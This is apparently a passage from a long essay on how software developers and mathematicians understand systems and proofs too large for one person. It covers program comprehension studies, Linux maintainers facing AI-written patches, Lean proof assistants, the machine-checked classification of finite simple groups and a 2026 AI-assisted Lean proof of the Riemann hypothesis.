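The shift towards reading for understanding is statistically significant, but part of it may be because the later survey left out searches that developers made from inside their code editors, which were about a third of the total. Only 10 of 583 people said they had not found what they wanted. That figure understates how often searches failed, because the survey appeared only after someone had clicked on a search result.

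Even with such tools, programmers spend far more time working out what code does than writing it. Xia, Bao and colleagues, in *Measuring Program Comprehension* (2018), recorded 3,148 working hours of computer activity by 78 professional developers at two Chinese companies over two weeks. Software classified the developers' activity based on their mouse and keyboard use and the programs they had open. By this measure, they spent 58% of their time on comprehension, 24% on navigation (moving around to find things) and 5% on editing code. The boundary between comprehension and navigation is debatable, and the software could not detect whether someone looking at a screen was thinking about the code, but a different way of classifying the time would be very unlikely to reverse the large gap between comprehension and editing.

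The researchers also replayed 200 sessions in which someone had spent more than 20 minutes trying to understand a piece of code. In 46% of them the code had too few comments, and in 38% it had meaningless names. One function opened five files using objects named br1 to br5. Developers kept going back to the definitions to check which was which, as one would expect if people can hold only about four unfamiliar items in mind. Names such as "prices" and "customers" would have made most of those checks unnecessary.

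### Linux and its maintainers

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers and, in modified form, Android phones. According to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026), the kernel had 41.6 million lines at the start of November 2026, of which 31.4 million were code and the rest comments and blank lines. This count is approximate. Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026) gave a higher total in July, though both counts came from the same program.

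Most of the Linux kernel's growth comes from drivers, the modules that operate particular pieces of hardware, while the code that manages memory and shares out processor time grows very little. AMD's graphics driver alone has about 6.35 million lines, according to OSTechNix. Someone who works on memory management can ignore nearly all of that driver because it sits behind an interface.

In Linux, which has no single employer to assign owners, a file in the source code lists the maintainers of each part. A contributor emails a proposed change, called a patch, to the right maintainers and to a public mailing list, where anyone can criticise it. Maintainers collect the patches they accept and pass them up, sometimes through other maintainers, to Linus Torvalds, who started Linux in 1991. He still has the final say but relies mostly on the maintainers' judgement. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports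 in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* that this version, released in October 2026, contained 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers. That is roughly 300 changes a day. More than a quarter of those developers had never contributed before.

### Does the understanding die with the team?

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers' main product is a theory in their heads, and that code and documents are secondary. Having this theory means being able to explain how the program relates to the activity it supports and why each part is the way it is, and to see how best to change the program to meet a new demand. Naur thought that no document could fully convey the theory, and that people acquire it by working alongside those who already have it. He would therefore have doubted that search tools, histories and tests add up to understanding.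 Naur called a program dead once the team that held its theory broke up, even if the program still ran, and he thought a new team would often do better to throw the old code away and start again.

Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group wrote it, and another set out to extend it. The second group had the full code and extensive notes on the design, and could consult the original group. They still proposed several additions that ignored features already in the compiler and would have spoiled its structure. The original group spotted these problems at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design. Years later, after other programmers had modified the compiler without the original group's help, Naur found that its original structure was still visible but that the additions had made it useless.

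That is one case, told by someone with a thesis to defend. A broader test is to see what happens when projects lose the people who know them best. Avelino, Passos and colleagues, in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), estimated how many developers each of 133 popular open-source projects could lose before it was in serious trouble. Their program worked as follows:

1. For each file, it scored every developer, giving credit for creating the file and for each later change to it, and taking some away for changes by other people.
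2. It counted the developers with high scores as the file's authors.
3. It removed the developer who was an author of the most files, then the next, and so on, until more than half of the files had no author left.

A project's truck factor is the number of developers who would have to be hit by a truck before the project was in serious trouble. It was one or two in 65% of the projects studied. Linux was one of the few that could lose dozens.

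The method assumes that the people who have changed a file understand it and nobody else does, which is roughly Naur's view expressed as a formula. When the researchers surveyed developers of 67 of the projects, 84% of those who gave valid answers agreed at least partly that the method had identified the main authors. Only 53% agreed at least partly with its estimate of how badly the project would suffer without them. The developers most often suggested documentation as a way to survive such a loss.

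In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019), Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues examined 1,932 popular open source projects and found that 315 had at some point lost all their main developers. Of those, 128 (41%) survived because new people took over. The new maintainers were mostly users who wanted the software to keep working, and they named lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the code as their main obstacles.

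So a program can outlive its team, though more often it does not. This result is evidence against Naur's strongest claim, that nobody can rebuild the theory from what the team leaves behind. But to count as alive, a project only has to have people who keep changing it, and Naur's compiler would have qualified even while its design decayed.

Tests and records also preserve some of what a team knew after its members leave. A test that expects whole minutes will fail if someone changes the code to return seconds, even if everyone who cared about minutes has left. At Google, specialists routinely update hundreds of thousands of files that they did not write, for example to move to a newer version of a programming language. They need little of Naur's theory, because the program should behave as it did before and tests can check much of that. Tests help less when programmers want the program to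 do something new. They record what a previous team wanted but seldom why, and nobody has yet written a test for the new behaviour. Two developers who had led work on rebuilding old systems with little documentation told Xia and colleagues that their teams spent more than 90% of their time trying to understand the systems. They said that recovering the lost understanding was extremely hard, but did not say it was impossible.

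### What operators know during an outage

Even people who work on a running system every day have an incomplete picture of it. In March 2017, engineers from several companies, including IBM and the online marketplace Etsy, met researchers in New York to compare outages they had dealt with. The meeting produced the *STELLA* report (2017), edited by David Woods, who studies how people manage complex systems.

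The report distinguishes the people who run a system from the system itself. Nobody can see the code executing or the data moving between machines, so operators build a mental model of the system from graphs, messages and the results of commands. Each person's model covers the parts they work with, and it goes out of date without warning because colleagues keep changing the system. Woods's general rule is that as a system becomes more complex, any one person's model of it rapidly becomes less accurate.

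The errors usually do no harm, but an outage exposes them. Suppose an online shop's pages suddenly take ten seconds to load. One engineer suspects the image server, because a similar problem started there last year. Another knows the images moved to a different server on Tuesday. A third can see that the database is busy but doesn't know which program is sending the requests, and a fourth recognises them as coming from a recommendation feature that was supposed to be off. None of them could have diagnosed the fault alone, and at least one started with a false belief about the system.

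Groups in the report's cases worked in much this way, gathering in a chat channel or on a call to say what they were seeing and try out explanations on one another. They made small changes partly to learn from the effects. Sometimes the outage also disabled a tool the engineers needed for the repair. In the reviews afterwards, people often discovered that the system did not work the way they had thought.

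The report also uses the term "dark debt" for weaknesses that come from unexpected interactions between parts, because nobody can see them until they cause a failure. The engineers at the meeting chose a few memorable outages to discuss, so the report cannot show how common these problems are. It does give a plausible account of how a group can repair a system that no member fully understands, provided the group includes people who know different parts well.

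### When AI writes the code

AI could make that condition less likely to hold. If programmers have an AI system write a module and never study it, there may be nobody who knows it well to join the call. Researchers have begun to test whether parts of this worry are justified in controlled experiments.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group averaged 50%, against 67% for those who wrote the code by hand, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who asked the assistant to explain things scored much better than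 those who had it do the work. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so this difference may be because more curious or capable programmers asked more questions.

In a smaller experiment, *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming* (2025), Qiao, Hundhausen and colleagues had 18 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar codebase with and without the AI assistant GitHub Copilot. The students worked faster and passed more tests with Copilot, and they understood the code about equally well either way. Their understanding also had little to do with how well they did on the task, which weakens the case for taking working code as a sign that its author understands it. With only 18 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in understanding.

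Other programmers also have to maintain code written with AI. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), Borg, Hewett and colleagues ran an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. One group added a feature to a web application, some with AI assistants and some without. A new group then extended that code without AI and without being told how it had been written. They took about as long with the AI-assisted code as with the rest, and the quality of their work was similar. The experiment only tested a single feature, though, and a person had guided the assistant.

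In all three experiments, people worked on small tasks and mostly directed the AI closely. No experiment followed a team for years while AI agents wrote most of its code, the situation where Naur's argument would apply most strongly.

At the start of each Linux release cycle, Torvalds accepts new work for about two weeks. The project had been taking in about 12,000 to 14,000 changes in that period, but it took in 19,671 for Linux 7.4 in autumn 2026. The news site Phoronix, quoted by Slashdot, attributes the recent rise to AI. The number of contributors has also grown. In *Development statistics for 6.19*, Corbet (2026) counted a record 2,141 developers for that release, which came out in February, and Linux 7.3 had nearly 900 more than that by October.

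The number of people who know each part well has not kept pace. Jakub Kicinski, who helps maintain Linux's networking code, estimated that a third to a half of the 648 patches accepted for the next release looked like low-priority fixes and clean-ups produced with AI. He told colleagues, "We are completely overwhelmed, of course". In November Lorenzo Stoakes, an engineer at Arm, announced that he would mostly stop reviewing code outside the areas he maintains. He had gone from seeing AI-generated work once a week to finding it in half of what he reviewed, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026).

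Many of these patches fix real faults, including security holes that AI found and people had missed for years. But an AI system can write a plausible patch in minutes, while a maintainer still has to work out whether it belongs. In response, maintainers are using AI to review patches too. Kicinski's team uses several leading models, though he warns that they "can only do so much". *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that the wider project has also adopted AI review and no longer requires contributors to label AI-assisted patches. The lead developer of one part of Linux says fixes there now arrive faster than new bug reports. Torvalds thinks most other areas have not reached that point.

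## Proof assistants: how mathematicians build proofs too long to survey

Chip designers and programmers use software to check their work, but mathematicians have mostly depended on one another. An author writes a proof, other experts read it, and if they find no mistakes, people start to use the result. This becomes difficult when a proof is too long for anyone to read.

The extreme case is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation in the collection, and every operation can be undone by one in the collection. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers, and the classification lists every finite simple group. Each belongs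 to one of three broad families or is one of 26 exceptions, the largest of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ operations.

### A proof that nobody has read in full

More than a hundred mathematicians worked for over 30 years on the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Steingart (2012), in *A Group Theory of Group Theory*, puts its length at 300 to 500 articles and 5,000 to 10,000 journal pages, and later estimates go up to 15,000. Nobody formally managed the project. Daniel Gorenstein came closest, with a 16-step plan in 1971 that guided its later stages. Much of the work depended on personal contact. Group theorists exchanged students and shared unpublished drafts, and mathematicians outside their circle found it hard to contribute.

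In *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, the philosophers Habgood-Coote and Tanswell use Steingart's history to ask how well anyone had checked the result. Some of the checking was incomplete. Paul Fong, who reviewed a 260-page paper from 1970, wrote that "he has neither read nor followed all of the details". Gorenstein told an interviewer that neither he nor the referee could follow a proof by John Walter.

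Group theorists knew that many of the papers had mistakes, but they called these "local errors", meaning that a specialist could fix them with known methods. They also argued that so many people had approached the subject from so many directions that somebody would have noticed a serious error by then. Not everyone was reassured. When a colleague asked John Thompson, who won a Fields Medal for his work on the classification, to imagine that he had to find a group missing from the list before he could enter heaven, Thompson said he would have no chance.

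The argument had already failed once. Gorenstein announced that the proof was complete as of February 1981, but mathematicians had only a faulty sketch for one class of groups, called quasithin. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed this gap in 2004 with a work of more than a thousand pages. According to *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Harada and Solomon later had to fill in another case that the proof had left out.

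By then many of the experts were old. Some results had never appeared in print because everyone in the field knew them, and much of the skill in using the methods had passed from teacher to student. Smith said in 2015, "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget." A few of the experts have been publishing a shorter second-generation proof since 1994, which they expect to fill eleven volumes. Naur had the same fear about programs and the teams that write them. A program still runs after its team has gone, though, while a proof full of local errors is convincing only while somebody can correct them.

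### Who knows the proof?

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell distinguish knowing that the theorem is true from knowing its proof. Anyone can know the theorem is true by trusting the experts, just as most people know that the Higgs boson exists. To know the proof, a person has to understand its main steps and be able to carry out most of them. No individual knows the proof of the classification in that sense. Perhaps a dozen people had a fairly detailed overview when the project ended, but none of them had mastered every technique.

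Habgood-Coote and Tanswell conclude that the community knows the proof, as NASA knows how to make a space shuttle. A programmer can design the software, a chemist can make the fuel, and what they each know adds up to the whole. Similarly, each group theorist understood their own papers, and a few people at the centre knew how the papers fitted together. This understanding was tool-mediated, though the group theorists had hardly any tools beyond journals and meetings.

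This answer requires every part of the proof to have someone who understands it. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell admit in a footnote that this may no longer have been true by 2004, in which case the community that knows the proof would have to include its dead members. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, is more sceptical. He has cited the classification as a reason to worry that nobody will be able to reconstruct some proofs in 20 years' time, and he promotes a different way of recording them.

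### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software in which people write a proof so that a computer can check every step. Lean is one of the most widely used. A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs in a language that looks like computer code. This three-line example proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (a b m n : Nat) (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) : a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
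  rw [ha, hb]
  rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

The first line names and states the theorem. The letters *a*, *b*, *m* and *n* stand for natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The assumption called *ha* is that *a* is twice *m*, and *hb* is that *b* is twice *n*, so both *a* and *b* are even. The claim, which comes after the last single colon, is that *a* + *b* is twice *m* + *n*, and therefore even too. The word "by" starts the proof.

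The second line uses the two assumptions to replace *a* with 2 × *m* and *b* with 2 × *n* in the claim. Lean then displays what remains to prove, which is 2 × *m* + 2 × *n* = 2 × (*m* + *n*).

The third line uses Nat.mul_add, a theorem from Lean's library about multiplying out brackets, to turn the right-hand side into 2 × *m* + 2 × *n*. Both sides are now identical, so the proof is finished. If the first line had mistakenly given *a* + *b* as twice *m* × *n*, Lean would have reported an error at the third line, because there would be no sum in brackets to multiply out.

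The command "rw" (for "rewrite") is a program, and other commands run long searches for a proof. Users do not have to trust any of them. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) explains that these commands produce a proof in a much simpler language, where each step follows from a basic rule of logic or an earlier theorem. A small program called the kernel then checks every step by the same rules, whether a person or a program wrote the proof. If a bug in a command or a false suggestion from an AI system makes the proof invalid, the kernel rejects it.

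### What people still have to trust

The kernel itself could have a soundness bug, meaning one that lets someone prove a false statement. A single such bug is enough to make every statement provable, because any statement follows from a contradiction. Such bugs are rare, but Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, mentions one in Lean. Careful projects also run their proofs through separately written checkers, which are unlikely to have the same bug.

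Lean also lets people assume things without proving them, by adding an axiom or writing "sorry" where a proof should go. A one-line command lists all the axioms a theorem depends on, including any "sorry". Reservoir's *odd-order* (2026) shows the command's output for a Lean proof of the odd order theorem, which concerns groups with an odd number of elements and is a major part of the classification. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

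Finally, people have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Lean cannot do this, just as no tool can compare a chip's specification with what the company wanted. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a theorem about *a* − *b* may not mean what a newcomer expects. If someone leaves out a condition or gets a definition wrong, the kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. In a pilot study by Nie and colleagues, AI agents translated ten items from the literature into Lean, and without review only six of the translations were correct.

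Reading a statement is usually far less work than reading its proof, but someone still has to do it. The statement of the odd order theorem takes two lines of Lean, plus the definitions behind them, while the original proof ran to 255 pages. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to Xena's post, AI-written code needs certain tests before anyone relies on it, and nobody had yet systematically run them on these papers.

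### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal winner at the University of Bonn, had proved a theorem with Dustin Clausen that lets mathematicians use algebra on many problems about real numbers that had needed other methods. Scholze thought it might be his most important theorem yet, but he was not entirely sure the proof was right. It combined several distant fields, and as far as he knew nobody else had dared to go through the details. He later wrote that he had been "essentially unable to keep all the objects in my 'RAM'" (a computer's working memory), and he thought readers would have the same problem. He had run into much the same limit as Halford's participants did with their bar graphs.

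The mathematician Johan Commelin wanted to check the proof in Lean, but worried that other mathematicians would not care if he spent two years confirming what they already believed. According to Quanta (2021), he asked Scholze to say publicly that the work was important. Scholze did so on 5 December 2020 in *Liquid tensor experiment*, a post on Buzzard's blog in which he challenged readers to formalize the proof, that is, to write it out so that a computer can check it.

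By 20 January 2021 Commelin, Buzzard and Adam Topaz had written the target statement in Lean. In a forum thread called *liquid tensor experiment* (2021), Commelin described two strands of work that people could pursue independently. The team reached its first milestone, the technical core of the argument, around the end of May 2021. It finished the whole proof on 14 July 2022, according to the Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022). About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists wrote roughly 90,000 lines of code.

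They divided the work with a blueprint, a document in ordinary mathematical language that breaks the proof into definitions and lemmas (small theorems used to prove a larger one). Software links each item to its counterpart in Lean and draws a graph of which lemmas depend on which, with colours to show what is finished. A newcomer could find an unfinished lemma on the graph and start on it.

In June 2021 Scholze wrote that the project had verified the entire part of the argument he had been unsure about. He had also learned why the proof had to leave the real numbers for a more arithmetical setting, which he had not understood when he posted the challenge. The team had to formalize some geometry of convex shapes, and this led him to see that the key step replaces a non-convex problem about real numbers with a convex one about whole numbers. Commelin had also found a simpler substitute for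 one of the proof's most abstract ingredients. These insights came from people who had to restate the argument in small, explicit pieces, while the kernel confirmed only that each step was valid.

### Working with only the nearest statements

Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, explain how contributors could work on a proof that its author could not hold in mind. An abstraction boundary separates what people may assume about a mathematical object from how someone constructed it. This is Parnas's information hiding applied to mathematics. For example, Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, builds the real numbers from infinite sequences of fractions. But as Asher and Pellegrino (2026) point out in *Lean Census*, nearly all the library uses only the basic properties of the real numbers, so someone could replace the construction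 without changing much else.

In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, the team worked roughly as follows:

1. Someone stated a fact that the project would need and wrote "sorry" in place of the proof.
2. Everyone else could start using the fact at once.
3. Someone split it into smaller facts, each with its own "sorry", and repeated this until the pieces were small enough to prove.
4. Contributors replaced each "sorry" with a proof, in any order.

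The project needed to know that condensed abelian groups, the objects in Scholze's theory, behave like ordinary groups in several standard ways. People working on other parts of the project relied on this before anyone had proved it, so their work could not depend on the details of the proof.

Lean also hides the contents of a finished proof. Other proofs can use the theorem's statement but nothing constructed inside its proof. In ordinary papers, mathematicians often write "by the proof of Lemma 5", which forces the reader to go back and study that proof. In Lean, someone who needs a construction from inside a proof has to move it out and give it a name.

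Contributors therefore only had to keep track of the definitions and statements directly connected to their task. Commelin and Topaz say that people did not have to remember or even understand the whole project. When the team changed a central definition to cover more cases, only proofs that relied on the details of the old version could fail, and Lean flagged each one that did.

The final theorem depends on several thousand definitions, and an error in any of them could have made it trivial. Commelin and Topaz give the example of a malicious contributor who defines a central construction, Ext, so that it always gives zero. Since the theorem is that certain Ext groups are zero, it would then be true but worthless. To catch such errors, the team wrote a folder of examples that show the definitions behaving as mathematicians expect, including a known case where Ext does not give zero. Like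 tests of a program, these examples don't prove that the definitions are right, but they provide evidence and are far shorter than the definitions.

### Twenty-two million questions

The Liquid Tensor Experiment started from an existing proof. The Equational Theories Project, which the mathematician Terence Tao launched in September 2024, used Lean to organise new research by people who mostly did not know one another.

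The project studied operations that, like addition, combine two things into one. Such an operation is written *x* ◇ *y*. Some operations obey the commutative law, *x* ◇ *y* = *y* ◇ *x*, and some obey the associative law, (*x* ◇ *y*) ◇ *z* = *x* ◇ (*y* ◇ *z*). The commutative law does not imply the associative law. For example, taking the average of two numbers is commutative because their order makes no difference, but it is not associative, because (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 4 is 2 while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 4) is 1.

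There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. The project asked whether the first law implies the second for every ordered pair of different laws, which makes 4,694 × 4,693, or 22,028,942 questions. Its contributors had answered all of them by 14 April 2025. About 37% of the implications are true.

Computers settled most of the questions. One search covered all 4.3 billion operations on sets of two, three or four elements, and 524 of them were enough to refute 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications. Other programs searched for proofs of the true implications. People needed delicate constructions to refute perhaps two dozen of the false ones, and refuting the hardest took several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean.

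More than fifty people from different countries and professions contributed. Earlier online collaborations in mathematics relied on moderators to read and judge each contribution, which would have been unworkable with millions of results. In this project, contributors claimed tasks on a public list and submitted Lean code. A server checked the code automatically, so nobody had to know whether the contributor was competent or whether a person or a search program had produced the proof.

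People still had to trust each other in places. Bolan and colleagues emphasise that maintainers had to review the definitions, since Lean would accept correct proofs about the wrong thing. Putting all 22 million answers through Lean would also have taken too long, so contributors formalized 10,657 implications and 586,925 refutations, and ordinary programs that Lean did not check worked out the rest. For example, if one law implies a second and the second implies a third, the first implies the third. The maintainers also missed some things, and the project developed one piece of theory from scratch before anyone noticed that Mathlib already had it.

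### Mathlib and its reviewers

Both projects built on Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems that Lean users have been writing since 2017. By late 2026 it had about 2.36 million lines, and Asher and Pellegrino count 254,173 definitions, theorems and similar items written by contributors. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics*, which counts differently, lists 220,675 theorems and 588 contributors. The community's year-end review, *2021*, listed 72,847 theorems and 209 contributors, so the theorem count has tripled in about five years.

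People review every addition to Mathlib because they want the library to be useful as well as correct. According to *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026), at least two maintainers must review each addition, and they usually review work in their own fields. Like Linux maintainers, they now face a surge of submissions written with AI.

Asher and Pellegrino compared three libraries whose contributions people review, including Mathlib, with four that AI systems wrote with little human review. In the AI-written libraries, 14 to 37% of items were private, meaning no other file could use them, compared with 1 to 4% in the human-reviewed ones. The AI systems also proved more intermediate facts inside a single proof, where other proofs can't reuse them, though the same is true of Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs. The kernel accepts both kinds of library, but people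 would probably find the AI-written ones harder to build on.

### The classification, checked by machine

In October 2026 the AI startup Axiom completed the first computer-checked proof of the whole classification. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says that its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days. The result is about 43.1 million lines of Lean, slightly more than the Linux kernel. Nie and colleagues give figures for earlier projects, though line counts in different proof assistants are only roughly comparable:

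| Theorem | Proof assistant | Lines | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd order theorem | Rocq | about 150,000 | 6 years |
| Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres | HOL Light and Isabelle | about 500,000 | 11 years |
| Scholze and Clausen's theorem | Lean | about 90,000 | 18 months |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Lean | about 43.1 million | 24 days |

While following the original proof, the agents found a mistake that the experts had missed in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that a claim in a 1986 proof by John Walter, whose earlier work Gorenstein could not follow, fails for one group. It also reports 33 other major logical discrepancies in the published proofs. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, writes that the theorem is true although the proof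 was wrong. The formal proof takes a different route, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

The group theorists were right to expect the classification to survive. Their argument that somebody would have noticed a serious error looks weaker, since this one stood for 40 years. The error was probably more than a local one. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell count an error as easily fixable only if experts can correct it without substantial new mathematics, and this repair required a new theorem. It helped that Axiom could still work with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who co-wrote the second-generation proof, and the repair built on a theory Solomon had developed in 1976.

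A computer can now recheck the proof after all of its experts are gone. But people still have to confirm that the formal statement is the right one, which is harder than for the odd order theorem because just listing the simple groups precisely takes a lot of mathematics. Reading the 43 million lines won't teach anyone the methods that Smith was afraid of forgetting, but mathematicians still have the original papers and the second-generation volumes for that.

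## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis: checked by machine before anyone understood it

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026 as code, without a paper. The classification of finite simple groups, by contrast, had a proof on paper decades before Axiom formalized it in Lean.

The zeta function is a formula whose zeros, the inputs for which it gives 0, control how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all these zeros lie on one straight line, except those at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

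There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula gives about 78,628, which is 130 too high. The Riemann hypothesis guarantees that, as the limit rises, the formula's error never grows much faster than the limit's square root, which is 1,000 for a limit of a million. Thousands of published results assume that the hypothesis is true.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. He posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments. The archive is about seven times the size of Mathlib. It also proves the matching statement for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern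 primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. The note describes the mathematics only in fragments, and Alpöge admits in it that he has not mastered large parts of the argument.

### How long the written version was

Alpöge wrote in his note that prose versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he thought too unreadable to post. Many news reports repeated the figure. On 23 November he wrote on X that it had been a joke, according to Le Fil IA's *« C'était une blague »* (2026). Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. Alpöge has not published the text, so nobody else can check its length.

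Even 60,000 pages is four times the highest estimate for the classification. Some of that was padding. Alpöge said he had let the Lean version grow because he had not expected to produce anything readable, and he guessed that most of it would turn out to be unnecessary.

### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard had set out on his blog, Xena, four questions to ask about any proof that an AI system has written in Lean:

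1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a lookalike?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the software and its library, answered yes to all four questions. Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified both the theorem and its proof.

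Buzzard uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how easily a formal statement can go wrong. The theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. If someone writes this in Lean for all natural numbers, the formal version is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A Lean expert would notice this error at once in a two-line statement. But the statement of the classification rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's code proved the theorem. Some of the Lean code that OpenAI released in October has a more basic gap, since it never states the main result of the paper for about 38 of 290 theorems.

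The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case because Mathlib already contained a short definition of it. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described that work more than a year earlier. The definition requires every complex number at which the zeta function is 0 to have a real part of ½, except for −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the point 1, where the function has no proper value. Because this definition already existed, Alpöge could not have worded the statement to suit the proof, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out.

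The wording for Dirichlet L-functions had no such history. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* notes that the release included its own statements, two of which depend on a strict inequality. If "greater than" became "greater than or equal to", those two would be false, because they would also cover zeros that are not on the critical line.

**Compiling the code** takes a large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he refused to make any claims about the proof until the company lent him one with 96 processor cores. Andrew Sutherland at MIT compiled the whole Riemann archive on the day of its release. Dozens of other people then did the same and got identical output.

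**Proving the right theorem.** To rule out a rigged definition somewhere in the 17 million lines, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the theorem statements and relying only on Mathlib. Two independently written programs confirmed that these statements match the theorems the archive proves. Sutherland also confirmed that the archive's copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, as he records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

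To guard against bugs in Lean's kernel, the volunteers had Lean export the proof as about 62 gigabytes of raw data and ran it through checkers that different people had written in different programming languages. Because the export is only data, malicious code hidden in the archive could not interfere with the checking. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as the usual axioms of set theory are sound. Con-leche checked the whole export in just over three minutes on a large machine.

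No checker rejected anything, but older versions of two could not handle one kind of definition in the proof, and another hit its time limit on five files until Sutherland raised the limit. Maier reports that the slowest test, which checks the entire export with Lean's own kernel in one run, was still unfinished on the morning of 22 November, although by then the kernel had accepted every file separately.

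Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, repeated the main checks on the university's computers and got the same result. The proof could still be invalid only if several separately written programs shared a bug and the proof relied on it. Sutherland put the chance that anything was wrong at "approximately zero".

### What mathematicians still lack

*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Mathematicians were in the same position as someone who has only multiplied out the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1.

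They also lacked methods they could use elsewhere. Number theorists study many L-functions besides Dirichlet's and expect a similar hypothesis to hold for each. To adapt the proof, they have to know which steps would work for any L-function and which depend on special properties of Dirichlet's. A kernel's acceptance of the proof doesn't show which are which.

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell say that the mathematical community knows the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Nobody could say the same of the Riemann hypothesis proof on 20 November, because even Alpöge did not understand every part of it and nobody else had seen any of it.

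The mathematician Henry Cohn had argued two months earlier that such gaps cause practical problems. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that people can't simply ask for answers and do without the reasons, because without understanding, they can't work out which answers they need.

Terence Tao had also seen the situation coming. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay from August, warned that a verified proof of a major result might soon exist that no human understood well enough to explain. Tao separates generating a proof from digesting it. A solution to an open problem goes through five stages:

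1. Someone finds a proof.
2. People or computers verify it.
3. Someone explains it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians absorb it, accept it and start to use it.
5. The result enters the standard theory of the field, in its natural generality and with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

AI greatly speeds up the first two stages, so Tao expects proofs to pile up waiting for the later ones, which he calls proof indigestion. He considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable, and the one where AI can help least. He also thinks AI-written explanations can be too smooth, making the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. In a proof written by a person, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows readers where the difficulty lies.

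Tao's rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. Alpöge's release came too early by that rule. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well digested they were, and put this one last.

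### Does an unreadable proof count?

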